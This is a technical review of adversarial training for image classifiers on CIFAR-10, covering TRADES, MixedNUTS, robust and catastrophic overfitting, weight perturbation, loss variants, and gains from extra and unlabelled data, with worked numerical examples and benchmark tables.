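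This counters the claim that a trade-off must exist on every dataset. But the proof defines the rule using the correct labels, so it does not show how to find it. A network learns from a limited number of images and may not find the rule even though it exists. The invalid images in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues are another difficulty, because even when two test images are far apart, an allowed change to one of them can produce a picture that people would label differently.

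Clean and robust accuracy have risen together since 2018, so much of the 2018 model's loss of clean accuracy came from the training methods and data of the time. Some trade-off may still be unavoidable at a perturbation size of 8/255.

### Mixing a robust classifier with an ordinary one

Two of the eight highest entries in the CIFAR-10 table accept that a single network is hard to make both accurate and robust, and use two. Adaptive smoothing, the method of Bai and colleagues, runs an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one on the same image and mixes the probabilities that they give to each class i:

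$$p_i=(1-\alpha)\,p_i^{\text{ordinary}}+\alpha\,p_i^{\text{robust}}.$$

The ordinary classifier is easy to fool, so one might expect the mixture to be easy to fool too. What saves it is that adversarially trained networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. In these invented examples the picture shows a dog and α is 0.75:

| Situation | Ordinary model: dog, cat | Robust model: dog, cat | Mixture: dog, cat | Answer |
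|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, robust model wrong but unsure | 0.98, 0.01 | 0.35, 0.45 | 0.51, 0.34 | dog |
| Attack, robust model confident | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.70, 0.20 | 0.53, 0.40 | dog |
| Attack, robust model hesitant | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.38, 0.48 | cat |

At worst, the ordinary model gives the correct class a probability of 0 and one wrong class a probability of 1. The combined prediction is still correct if the robust model's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for every other class by at least (1 − α)/α, which is one third in this example. If α is below one half, the required margin is greater than 1, which is impossible, so the robust model needs at least half the weight.

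Adaptive smoothing lets α vary from image to image. An extra network works like a detector of adversarial examples and raises α when an image looks suspicious. An attacker can try to fool this network as well, so Bai and colleagues added an attack to AutoAttack that pushes α down, and trained the extra network against strong attacks of this kind. They found it robust to the types of attack used in training, but this does not show how well it would resist other types.

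*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) drops the extra network and instead sharpens the difference in confidence. It uses a fixed α.

1. Replace the ordinary model's probabilities with 1 for its top class and 0 for the rest. Its confidence no longer matters, which is useful because ordinary networks are often extremely confident when an attack has fooled them.
2. Rescale the robust model's scores for each image to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
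3. Add a constant c to each score and push low scores towards zero.
4. Raise the size of each score to a power p, keep its sign, and multiply by a constant s.
5. Convert the results to probabilities and mix them with the ordinary model's vote.

Raising the scores to the power p in the fourth step increases large leads more than small ones. With p = 3, scores of 2.5 and 1.0 become 15.6 and 1.0, while scores of 1.5 and 1.3 become 3.4 and 2.2. The larger lead grows from 7.5 times the smaller one to about 12 times. In effect, the mixture follows the ordinary model unless the robust model predicts a different class with high confidence.

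Neither network needs retraining. The designers attack the robust model once on a small set of images, record its leads, and try 512 combinations of s, p and c, which takes seconds on a laptop. For each combination, they set α to keep about 98.5% of the robust model's correct answers under attack.

| | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust model inside MixedNUTS | 93.27% | 71.07% | 75.22% | 42.66% |
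| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% | 85.21% | 38.72% |

On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS gains 1.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.4 points of robust accuracy. The tradeoff is much better on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy rises 7.9 points and robust accuracy falls 0.9. Adaptive smoothing loses more robust accuracy than MixedNUTS, and on CIFAR-10 it gains almost no more clean accuracy.

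The robust accuracy figures in MixedNUTS come from the paper's own adaptive attack, and the method's first step blocks gradients, which is normally a reason for suspicion. MixedNUTS reports that the attack works around this, and on CIFAR-10 it lowered the score only from 70.08% to 69.71%. The defence also seems unlikely to collapse as many earlier ones did, because attacking the ordinary model cannot change the answer wherever the robust model keeps a large enough lead under every allowed perturbation. However, those leads could only be estimated by attacking the model, so a stronger attack might still lower the score by some points.

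Mixing eases the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, MixedNUTS achieved a better combination of the two than TRADES networks trained with several balances between them. A TRADES network enlarged to the size of the mixture did no better than the original, though Bai and colleagues had not retuned its training for the larger size.

However, the method does not add robustness. When an attack fools the mixture's ordinary half, the mixture has to rely on its robust half, and in these results it is always slightly less robust than the robust half alone. It is also still 4.3 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images than the best ordinary classifier. Raising robust accuracy still depends on better adversarial training.

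## Which changes to adversarial training made it work better?

The record of 73.71% belongs to a large network trained on 300 million synthetic images, so it reflects network size and extra data as well as the training procedure. Comparing networks of the same design, trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, isolates the effect of the training procedure. RobustBench has many such entries for the WideResNet-34-10, the design of the 2018 baseline.

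| Year | Training procedure | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES (ε = 0.031) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | Adversarial weight perturbation | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| 2022 | Stronger data augmentation | 88.71% | 57.81% |
| 2022 | Larger perturbations in training | 85.32% | 58.04% |
| 2024 | Decoupled Kullback-Leibler loss | 85.31% | 57.09% |
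| 2024 | Data filtering | 86.54% | 57.30% |

Robust accuracy rose by 14.0 points, all of it by 2022. This is a little under half of the 29.7-point rise in the overall record. Clean accuracy mostly fell, and the entry with stronger augmentation is the only later one in the table that beats the 2018 model on both measures.

The 58.04% result comes from Sravanti Addepalli and colleagues, who trained with perturbation bounds well above the 8/255 used for testing. Perturbations larger than 8/255 can change what a picture shows, so the team relaxed the requirement that the network keep its original answer for the largest ones.

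Not all of the 14 points came from new ideas. The same leaderboard includes a ResNet-50, released with a software library in 2019, that scores 49.25% after ordinary PGD adversarial training. It was trained with essentially the same objective as the 2018 model but scores five points higher, which suggests that the 2018 network was far from the best its method could produce.

### TRADES: a separate term for stability

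PGD adversarial training applies a single loss to the attacked image. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}} .$$

The natural error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where an allowed perturbation can change the answer. In AutoAttack's measurements, the 2018 model has a natural error of 12.9% and a boundary error of 43.1%. The TRADES network has a natural error of 15.1%, about two points higher, and a boundary error of 31.8%, about eleven points lower.

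TRADES assigns each part its own term in the loss. Let p(x) be the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes. The training problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[-\log p_y(x)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered image. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's predicted probabilities before and after the attack, which is zero when they match and grows as they differ more. The second term doesn't use the correct label, so the attack searches for the perturbation that changes the prediction most, whether or not the prediction was right. The training step then reduces that change, which pushes the decision boundary away from the images.

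The constant β sets the balance (the original paper writes it as 1/λ). Take two networks and one image of a dog, with only two classes:

| | Dog, before attack | Dog, after attack | Cross-entropy | KL | Loss, β = 1 | Loss, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.223 | 0.258 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Network B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.511 | 0.005 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Network A is more confident on the clean image but misclassifies the attacked one, while network B is less confident but classifies both correctly. The loss is lower for A when β = 1 and much lower for B when β = 6. An extremely large β would favour a network that outputs the same probabilities for every image, because its KL term is zero.

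For two-class problems, Zhang and colleagues prove that a loss of this kind gives an upper bound on how far the robust error exceeds the lowest natural error any classifier could achieve. The proof assumes the inner maximum is found exactly, but PGD only approximates it, so the evidence for TRADES is mainly empirical. TRADES won the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions. Zhang and colleagues reported about 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against about 47% for the best earlier defence. AutoAttack later lowered the TRADES figure to 53.08%.

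### When TRADES masks its own gradients

The KL term resembles logit pairing, an earlier technique that researchers dropped because it tended to mask gradients. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that TRADES sometimes does the same. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds, and some runs went wrong:

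| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Anyone who chose between these two networks by their clean and PGD accuracy would pick the second, which is half as robust.

How often this happens depends on β, the batch size and the learning rate. Li and colleagues ran each combination ten times and counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. With β = 1, every run was unstable. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable at a batch size of 128, seven at 256 and none at 512. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 also prevented the instability at a batch size of 128. With β = 6, no combination produced more than one unstable run in ten. Instability was more common on CIFAR-100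 than on CIFAR-10.

The simplest way to detect the fault is the comparison that Li and colleagues used for counting, which works like AutoAttack's built-in warning. A measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is cheap enough to follow during training:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k)=\max_{\delta\in S}\big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\;\nabla_x L(x^k)\big\rangle ,$$

where xᵏ is the image after k attack steps. It estimates how much further the loss could rise if the attack went on in the direction of the current gradient. For a single pixel with an original value of 100 and ε = 8, an attack that stops at 104 where the slope is 0.5 leaves (108 − 104) × 0.5 = 2 unclaimed, while one that reaches 108 leaves nothing. In the unstable runs this value jumped within one epoch (one pass through the training images), because the gradient kept changing direction and PGD could not settle. PGD accuracy barely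 moved.

A third sign is that, in some epochs of the unstable runs, training accuracy was higher on attacked images than on clean ones. The same was true of the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples. Li and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted to the perturbations that TRADES generates. Some runs recovered without help, and their clean training accuracy dropped slightly as they did so. This suggested the remedy of adding Gaussian noise to the training images whenever FOSC exceeds a threshold. The leaderboard's figure for TRADES is not inflated in this way, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack.

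### Robust overfitting

An ordinary image classifier can usually keep training long after it has fitted its training images without getting worse on new ones. In 2020 Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter showed that adversarially trained classifiers do get worse. They trained networks with PGD for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked shortly after the first cut, then declined for the rest of the run, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy ended about eight points below its peak. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

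The solution to overfitting was to keep the version of the network from the point in training when it performed best on held-out images. Standard remedies, such as penalties on large weights and augmentation methods that blend images or blank out parts of them, did no better on their own.

Early stopping changed how people interpreted earlier comparisons. The public code for TRADES cut the learning rate after 75 epochs and stopped one epoch later, close to peak robust accuracy. Many comparisons had tested a new method stopped near its peak against PGD training that had run to the end and lost several points of robust accuracy. When it was also stopped early, plain PGD training roughly caught up. Rice and colleagues' network has 53.42% robust accuracy on the leaderboard, against 53.08% for TRADES, although theirs is a WideResNet-34-20, which is twice as wide.

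The more recent *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* compares PGD training and TRADES on the same networks with the same training schedule. On a WideResNet-34-10, PGD training scored 48.18% under AutoAttack and TRADES scored 49.33%. On a ResNet-18, they scored 44.28% and 46.98%. So the loss seems to account for one to three points, and most of the nine-point gap between the 2018 model and TRADES on the leaderboard must have other causes. Both WideResNet figures are below what TRADES achieved in 2019, so the shared schedule may not have suited TRADES.

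### Perturbing the weights as well as the image

Early stopping avoids the decline without explaining it. Dongxian Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that robust overfitting goes along with a loss that rises steeply when the network's weights change a little. A network in a flat region of the loss tends to carry over better to new images. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), looks for flat regions by attacking the weights too:

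$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta+v,\;x+\delta,\;y)\Big].$$

Here v is a change to the weights. Its size in each layer l is limited to a fraction γ, typically 0.5%, of the size of that layer's weights. Each training step works as follows.

1. Run PGD on the images in the batch.
2. Take one gradient step that changes the weights to raise the loss on those images, within the limit.
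3. Compute the training gradient at these worse weights.
4. Restore the original weights and apply the gradient to them.

If the current weights sit at the bottom of a narrow dip in the loss, the perturbed weights lie on its steep side, and the gradient there pushes the network out. If the dip is wide, the perturbation barely changes the loss.

Wu and colleagues found that when they trained a PreActResNet-18 with plain adversarial training, its accuracy under a PGD attack peaked at 52.8% and fell to 44.4% by the end of training. With adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), it peaked at 55.4% and ended at 54.7%, so AWP almost removed the decline and raised the peak by 2.6 points. Combined with TRADES on the WideResNet-34-10, AWP reached the 56.17% in the table, 3.1 points above TRADES alone. That gain is an underestimate, because the AWP model was tested with a slightly larger perturbation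 bound. When the training set already included extra real images, AWP added only half a point (60.04% against 59.53%), because extra data also reduces overfitting.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) adds little to training time. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed one epoch on a WideResNet-28-10 at 0.192 GPU hours for AWP, 19% more than the 0.161 for TRADES.

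### Changing the loss again: MART and the decoupled KL loss

TRADES treats a clean image that the network already misclassifies like any other, and asks for the same wrong answer under attack. Yisen Wang and colleagues (2020) thought that such images deserved more attention. In their method, misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), the loss for one image is

$$-\log q_y-\log\big(1-\max_{k\neq y}q_k\big)+\lambda\,(1-p_y)\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),$$

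where p and q are the probabilities for the clean and the attacked image. The first two terms reward a high probability for the correct class on the attacked image and a low one for its strongest rival. The factor 1 − p_y does the reweighting. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image, the KL term has a weight of 0.1, and if it gives 0.3, the weight is 0.7.

MART does well under PGD, and much of that advantage disappears under AutoAttack. These are the matched WideResNet-34-10 results on CIFAR-10 from the paper on activation amplification:

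| Training | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 51.58% | 48.18% |
| TRADES | 52.69% | 49.33% |
| MART | 53.05% | 48.51% |

Reweighting misclassified images, as MART does, has at best a small effect on its own. MART's lead over plain adversarial training shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.3, and TRADES overtakes it. On the smaller ResNet-18, MART still leads plain adversarial training by 1.6 points but again trails TRADES. The leaderboard's MART network, a WideResNet-28-10 that also used extra real images, reaches 56.29%, which is 3.2 points below the 2019 model of the same size that learned from unlabelled images.

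The decoupled Kullback-Leibler loss, from Jiequan Cui and colleagues (2024), repairs the KL term itself. Call the network's scores for the clean image a and its scores for the attacked image b, so that p and q are the probabilities computed from them. Differentiating the KL divergence gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial b_j}=q_j-p_j,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial a_j}=\sum_k p_jp_k\big[(a_j-a_k)-(b_j-b_k)\big].$$

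The left-hand gradient is that of cross-entropy with the clean probabilities as the target. The right-hand gradient is that of a weighted squared error between the score differences for the clean image and those for the attacked image, with the weights pⱼpₖ and the attacked scores held fixed. The KL loss therefore combines two losses, the first acting only on the attacked image's scores and the second only on the clean image's.

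Seen this way, the loss has two weaknesses. The squared error moves the clean scores towards the attacked ones but never the reverse, and its weights for each image come from a single prediction. With two classes, the weight is 0.105 when the clean scores differ by 2 but only 0.007 when they differ by 5, so the squared error has almost no effect on images where the network is very confident. Cui and colleagues let the squared error change both sets of scores and replace each image's weights with averages for its class, so that an unusual prediction no longer determines its own weights.

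The measured gain from the decoupled loss is small. On the WideResNet-34-10 it reached 57.09%, 0.9 points above the AWP entry. Two WideResNet-28-10 networks that each used 20 million synthetic images give a closer comparison. The one with the decoupled loss scored 67.73% and the other 67.31%, a difference of 42 test images in 10,000, which could be chance. The network with the decoupled loss also had 0.3 points lower clean accuracy.

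### Cheaper training and its sudden failure

Training with seven-step PGD requires seven gradient computations to attack each batch and one more to update the weights, so it takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. In 2019 Ali Shafahi and colleagues avoided most of the extra computation with a method they called free adversarial training. A single backward pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the image, so they updated the network and the perturbation in the same step. They repeated this several times on each batch before moving on, and divided the number of epochs by the number of repeats to keep the total computation the same as in ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 this took about a seventh of the time of seven-step PGD training.

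You Only Propagate Once, also from 2019, confines most of the attack's computation to the network's first layer and takes about a quarter of the usual training time. In 2020, Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter returned to FGSM, the one-step attack that had failed badly in Mądry and colleagues' tests. They started the attack from a random point within the bound and trained a small network in minutes on one graphics processor.

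| Method | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD (2018) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Free training (2019) | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.11% | 41.47% |
| You Only Propagate Once (2019) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.20% | 44.83% |
| FGSM with random start (2020) | PreActResNet-18 | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| FGSM with gradient alignment (2020) | PreActResNet-18 | 79.84% | 43.93% |

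One-step training of a much smaller network came within one percentage point of the 2018 model's robust accuracy. Methods that use more computation have since reached higher robust accuracy than one-step training, which reached 42.43% in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*.

One-step training can also collapse without warning, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero within an epoch or so, while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply. Robust overfitting is slower and lowers robust accuracy by several points. In Lin's doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), FGSM training with a random start and a bound of 16/255 collapses in the ninth epoch. The random start therefore protects only partly against collapse and fails at larger bounds.

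The collapse is possible because FGSM always takes one step of the full allowed size. Suppose the loss is 0.3 at the start of the step, 4.0 halfway and 0.2 at the end. Training uses only the end point, so the training loss is low even though an attacker who stops halfway can easily fool the network. The gradient at the start no longer leads to the point of highest loss, and further training can lower the loss at the end point without lowering it halfway.

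According to Lin's thesis, shortly before a collapse the attack fails to mislead the network as intended on a few training examples. Fitting these abnormal examples distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them, and they soon dominate. Suppressing them with a penalty in the loss can prevent the collapse. Lin's second explanation is that the network comes to depend on shortcuts that defeat the one-step attack without providing real robustness. Small weight perturbations, adapted during training, disrupt these shortcuts, much as AWP counters robust overfitting.

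Gradient alignment, by Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion, addresses the cause more directly. It adds a penalty when the gradient at the image points in a different direction from the gradient at a random point nearby. If the two agree across the allowed set, the loss is almost linear there, which suits FGSM. The penalty made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM training, which removes most of the time saved by using FGSM.

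### Recent additions

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly adds components to the procedures above. Activation amplification and attenuation (A3) inserts a small module near the end of the network. For each image it splits the channels into two groups with a learned mask, adds up the size of the activations in all channels (s₁) and in the masked ones (s₂), and computes

$$f=\frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)} .$$

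The module then multiplies the masked channels by 1 − f and the others by f. With s₁ = 100 and s₂ = 30, f is 0.74, so the masked channels shrink to 26% of their size and the rest to 74%. During training, the module also enlarges the channels, in this example by a factor of 1.74 for the masked channels and 1.26 for the rest. Extra loss terms require the shrunken version to do better under attack than the enlarged one. The module adds less than 1% to the parameters of a WideResNet-34-10.

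*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* also retests two other recent add-ons. EMFF (2025) combines features from several layers according to how uncertain they are, and FTA2C (2026) aligns the features of clean and attacked images. These are AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10:

| Base training | No add-on | EMFF | FTA2C | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
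| PGD adversarial training | 48.18% | 49.10% | 48.10% | 51.62% |
| TRADES | 49.33% | 49.66% | 50.17% | 51.41% |
| MART | 48.51% | 49.94% | 49.18% | 50.59% |

A3 gains between 2.1 and 3.4 points, while competing methods gain at most 1.4. However, the baselines are weak, and even the best result in the table is below the 53.08% that TRADES reached in 2019.

The paper includes no adaptive attack on A3. A3 passes the paper's simpler checks, which are that more steps and larger bounds lower accuracy and that Square Attack is weaker than the white-box attacks. Other results still give some reason for suspicion. On a ResNet-18, A3 raises accuracy by 9.5 points under 100-step PGD but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack. Switching the module off in the trained network, which leaves only the effect of the altered training, lowers accuracy by 8.1 points under PGD and by 0.6 under AutoAttack. This suggests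 that the module mostly makes PGD less effective at test time. An obvious next test would be to generate perturbations with the module off and apply them with it on, since a similar method exposed the weakness of the neural ODE defence.

HICAT, a method by Luo and colleagues, changes only the training. It builds on inverse adversarial examples, which are images altered to make the network more confident in the right answer, and trains the network to give attacked images similar scores. Luo and colleagues found that much of the added confidence came from the background, which can be a useful clue, as snow is for a snowplough, or a misleading one. HICAT estimates which it is for each image and removes the background's influence accordingly. It uses a separate, pretrained robust network to locate the object.

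On the WideResNet-34-10, HICAT had 56.20% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 54.48% for its predecessor, DHAT, which always removed the background. Clean accuracy rose from 86.10% to 87.44%. The main tests use standard attacks, some with up to 500 steps, but none of them designed for HICAT. The lack of a tailored attack matters less here than for A3, because the finished classifier is an ordinary network with no added component to obstruct gradients.

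The choice of baselines matters more. Luo and colleagues list AWP at 53.90%, but the leaderboard's version, which combines AWP with TRADES, reaches 56.17% with the same network architecture. That nearly eliminates HICAT's lead. The 2022 entry with stronger augmentation beats HICAT on both clean accuracy (88.71%) and robust accuracy (57.81%).

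## How much of the gain came from more data and larger models?

On a WideResNet-34-10 trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, better training procedures raised robust accuracy from 44.04% to 58.04%. The 2024 record is 15.7 points higher, but its network is much larger (366 million parameters) and was also trained on 300 million synthetic images. RobustBench entries and papers that changed one thing at a time suggest that most of the 15.7 points came from data. Larger networks added about three points, mainly when trained on extra images.

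### Why robustness might need more images

Robust networks overfitted badly in 2018. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against PGD. It correctly classified nearly all the attacked training images but only 47% of the attacked test images. On MNIST the gap between training and test accuracy was small. They suspected that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were enough for ordinary learning but too few for robust learning.

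They proved that this can happen even in a very simple problem. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input is a list of d numbers,

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g,$$

where yθ is the average input of class y and g is random noise drawn from a standard normal distribution. The length of θ is √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The noise level σ is a constant times d^{1/4}, which for large d drowns out any single entry. One labelled example is enough to learn an ordinary classifier with an error of at most 1%. The number n of examples needed for a robust classifier under an ℓ∞ bound of ε is much larger:

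$$\frac{c_1\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d ,$$

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower limit, no learning algorithm can do noticeably better than giving the same answer every time.

A worked case shows what the extra training examples do. The classifier averages its labelled examples into a list of weights, w = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, and predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. Suppose d = 1,000,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, σ = 15 and ε = 0.25. The correct class then leads by an average of 1 per entry, regardless of the number of training examples. The attacker moves every entry by 0.25 against the sign of its weight, which reduces the lead per entry by 0.25 times the average absolute weight.

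| Labelled examples | Average size of a weight | Lead before the attack | Lead lost to the attack | Lead left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

After one example, the weights are nearly all noise. The noise does little harm on unaltered inputs because it mostly cancels out over a million entries, but an attacker can alter an input so that all the noise adds up in the same direction. Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise enough for the correct class to still score highest under attack.

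For a fixed ε, the extra data requirement grows like √d, which is about 55 for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image. The requirement depends heavily on the kind of data, and photographs look nothing like Gaussian noise, so this figure does not predict how much more data they would need. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose entries are all exactly 1 or −1. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust, but one that first rounds every entry back to 1 or −1 needs no more than an ordinary classifier, because rounding removes any small perturbation. MNIST digits are almost entirely black or white, which may be why robustness was so much easier to achieve on them.

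*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that a larger training set can leave a robust model further behind an ordinary one. Researchers therefore had to test whether more images would help on CIFAR-10.

### Learning from images without labels

Labelling images is expensive, but a large part of robustness does not depend on labels. The KL term in TRADES, for instance, never uses the correct label. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, made this precise by splitting the robust error into an accuracy part, which needs labels, and a stability part, which does not. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved a matching result for the Gaussian problem, where a robust classifier needs only as many labels as an ordinary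 one and the additional examples it needs can be unlabelled.

Their method for real images, robust self-training, has three steps.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, with no attack.
2. Use it to label the extra images. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network with TRADES on both sets together, with a weight w that sets how much the pseudo-labelled images count.

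The classifier in the first step only ever sees unaltered images, so it can be as accurate as possible and needn't be robust.

The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from. Most of its pictures show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with an eleventh class for "none of these". They took the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each of the ten real classes and left out any that closely resembled a test image. This gave them 500,000 extra images, ten times the original training set.

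The WideResNet-28-10 trained with extra unlabelled images in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon et al., 2019) kept 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack tried in the paper, against 55.4% for the published TRADES network. AutoAttack later lowered these figures to 59.53% and 53.08%, but most of the gain remained. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin et al., 2020) provides a cleaner comparison because it uses the same network and loss with and without the extra images. Adding the images raised robust accuracy by 7.5 points, from 51.91% to 59.45%.

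Carmon and colleagues tested how much it matters that extra images lack labels, using SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers that comes with 531,000 extra labelled images. At a bound of 4/255, training on the 73,000 core images gave 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels gave 86.0%, and adding them with their true labels gave 86.4%, so nearly all of the benefit came from the images rather than their true labels. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with 8,000 true labels and 500,000 unlabelled images beat one trained on all 50,000 labels without extra images. When the last step of self-training used ordinary training, the network reached 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, so extra data does not replace adversarial training.

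The returns diminished quickly. Carmon and colleagues got about half of the gain from the first 100,000 images, though they warn that they had not tuned the training for each amount. Gowal and colleagues selected images from the same collection again with a different classifier and compared three amounts:

| Extra real images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 90.95% | 57.29% |
| 500,000 | 90.68% | 59.12% |
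| 1,000,000 | 91.00% | 58.89% |

Repeated runs of the baseline varied by about a quarter of a point, so the last two rows are effectively equal. The plateau probably occurs because each additional image scores lower with the classifier that selects the images, and is less likely to show any of the ten classes.

### Larger networks and smoother activations

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 robust networks to find out which design choices mattered. Apart from the choice of images, most of the useful changes were worth about a point each:

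| Change | Gain without extra images | Gain with 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU activation instead of ReLU | 0.8 | 1.13 |
| Weight averaging | 1.41 | 0.73 |
| Deeper and narrower network (WideResNet-46-15 instead of 28-20) | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 70% extra images in each batch instead of 50% | – | 0.95 |

The usual activation function, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and has a kink at zero. SiLU multiplies each value z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which gives a smooth curve. Earlier work on ImageNet had attributed the benefit to smoothness itself, but the other smooth functions that Gowal and colleagues tried did not help consistently. The comparison of depth and width used two networks that take about the same time to train.

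They then combined the best choices. With extra real images, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 62.76% robust accuracy, up from the 59.53% of Carmon and colleagues. A WideResNet-70-16 trained the same way reached 65.87%, a gain of 3.1 points from a network more than seven times as large (267 million parameters instead of 36 million).

Without extra images, size seems to have helped much less. The WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.14%, just 0.3 points above a WideResNet-34-20 with 186 million parameters. That is a smaller step in size, but later results also suggest that size had a limited effect, since the smaller WideResNet-34-10 reached 58.04% without extra images. The extra images raised the WideResNet-70-16's score by 8.7 points. A large network can fit 50,000 images in many ways, most of which do not carry over to new images under attack.

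### Why augmentation began to work

The easiest way to get more training images is to alter copies of existing ones. This is called data augmentation, and most image classifiers are trained with it. Cutout blanks out a patch of the image, MixUp blends two images, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. Carmon and colleagues, Gowal and colleagues, and several other teams tried such methods with adversarial training and found no benefit.

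Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found that augmentation does help if one also averages the weights. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, which it updates after every training step:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow \tau\,\theta_{\text{avg}} + (1-\tau)\,\theta .$$

With τ = 0.995, each step's influence halves about every 140 steps. The averaged copy, which is used for testing, behaves like an ensemble of recent versions of the network.

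Averaging the weights from different points in training is useful when those versions of the network are equally good but make different mistakes. In ordinary adversarial training, robust overfitting soon makes each version a little worse than the last, so their average gets worse too. MixUp stopped this decline but kept performance below the usual peak, so earlier teams that looked only at the best single version saw no improvement. When Rebuffi and colleagues averaged the weights, the network trained with MixUp overtook the one without it. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), a later version of part of this work, supports this explanation by showing that the versions being averaged had the same overall accuracy but differed on individual images.

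CutMix worked best because it prevented the decline in robust accuracy without lowering the peak. Without extra images, it raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 60.07%, two points above the best RobustBench entry trained without them. RobustBench does not list this network.

### Images from a generator

Augmented images stay close to the originals. Rebuffi and colleagues found the closest CIFAR-10 image to each of 10,000 augmented images, using a measure of visual similarity. For all three augmentation methods, the closest match was usually a training image. For pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the match was about as likely to come from the test set as from the training set, so these pictures covered parts of the image distribution that the training set missed.

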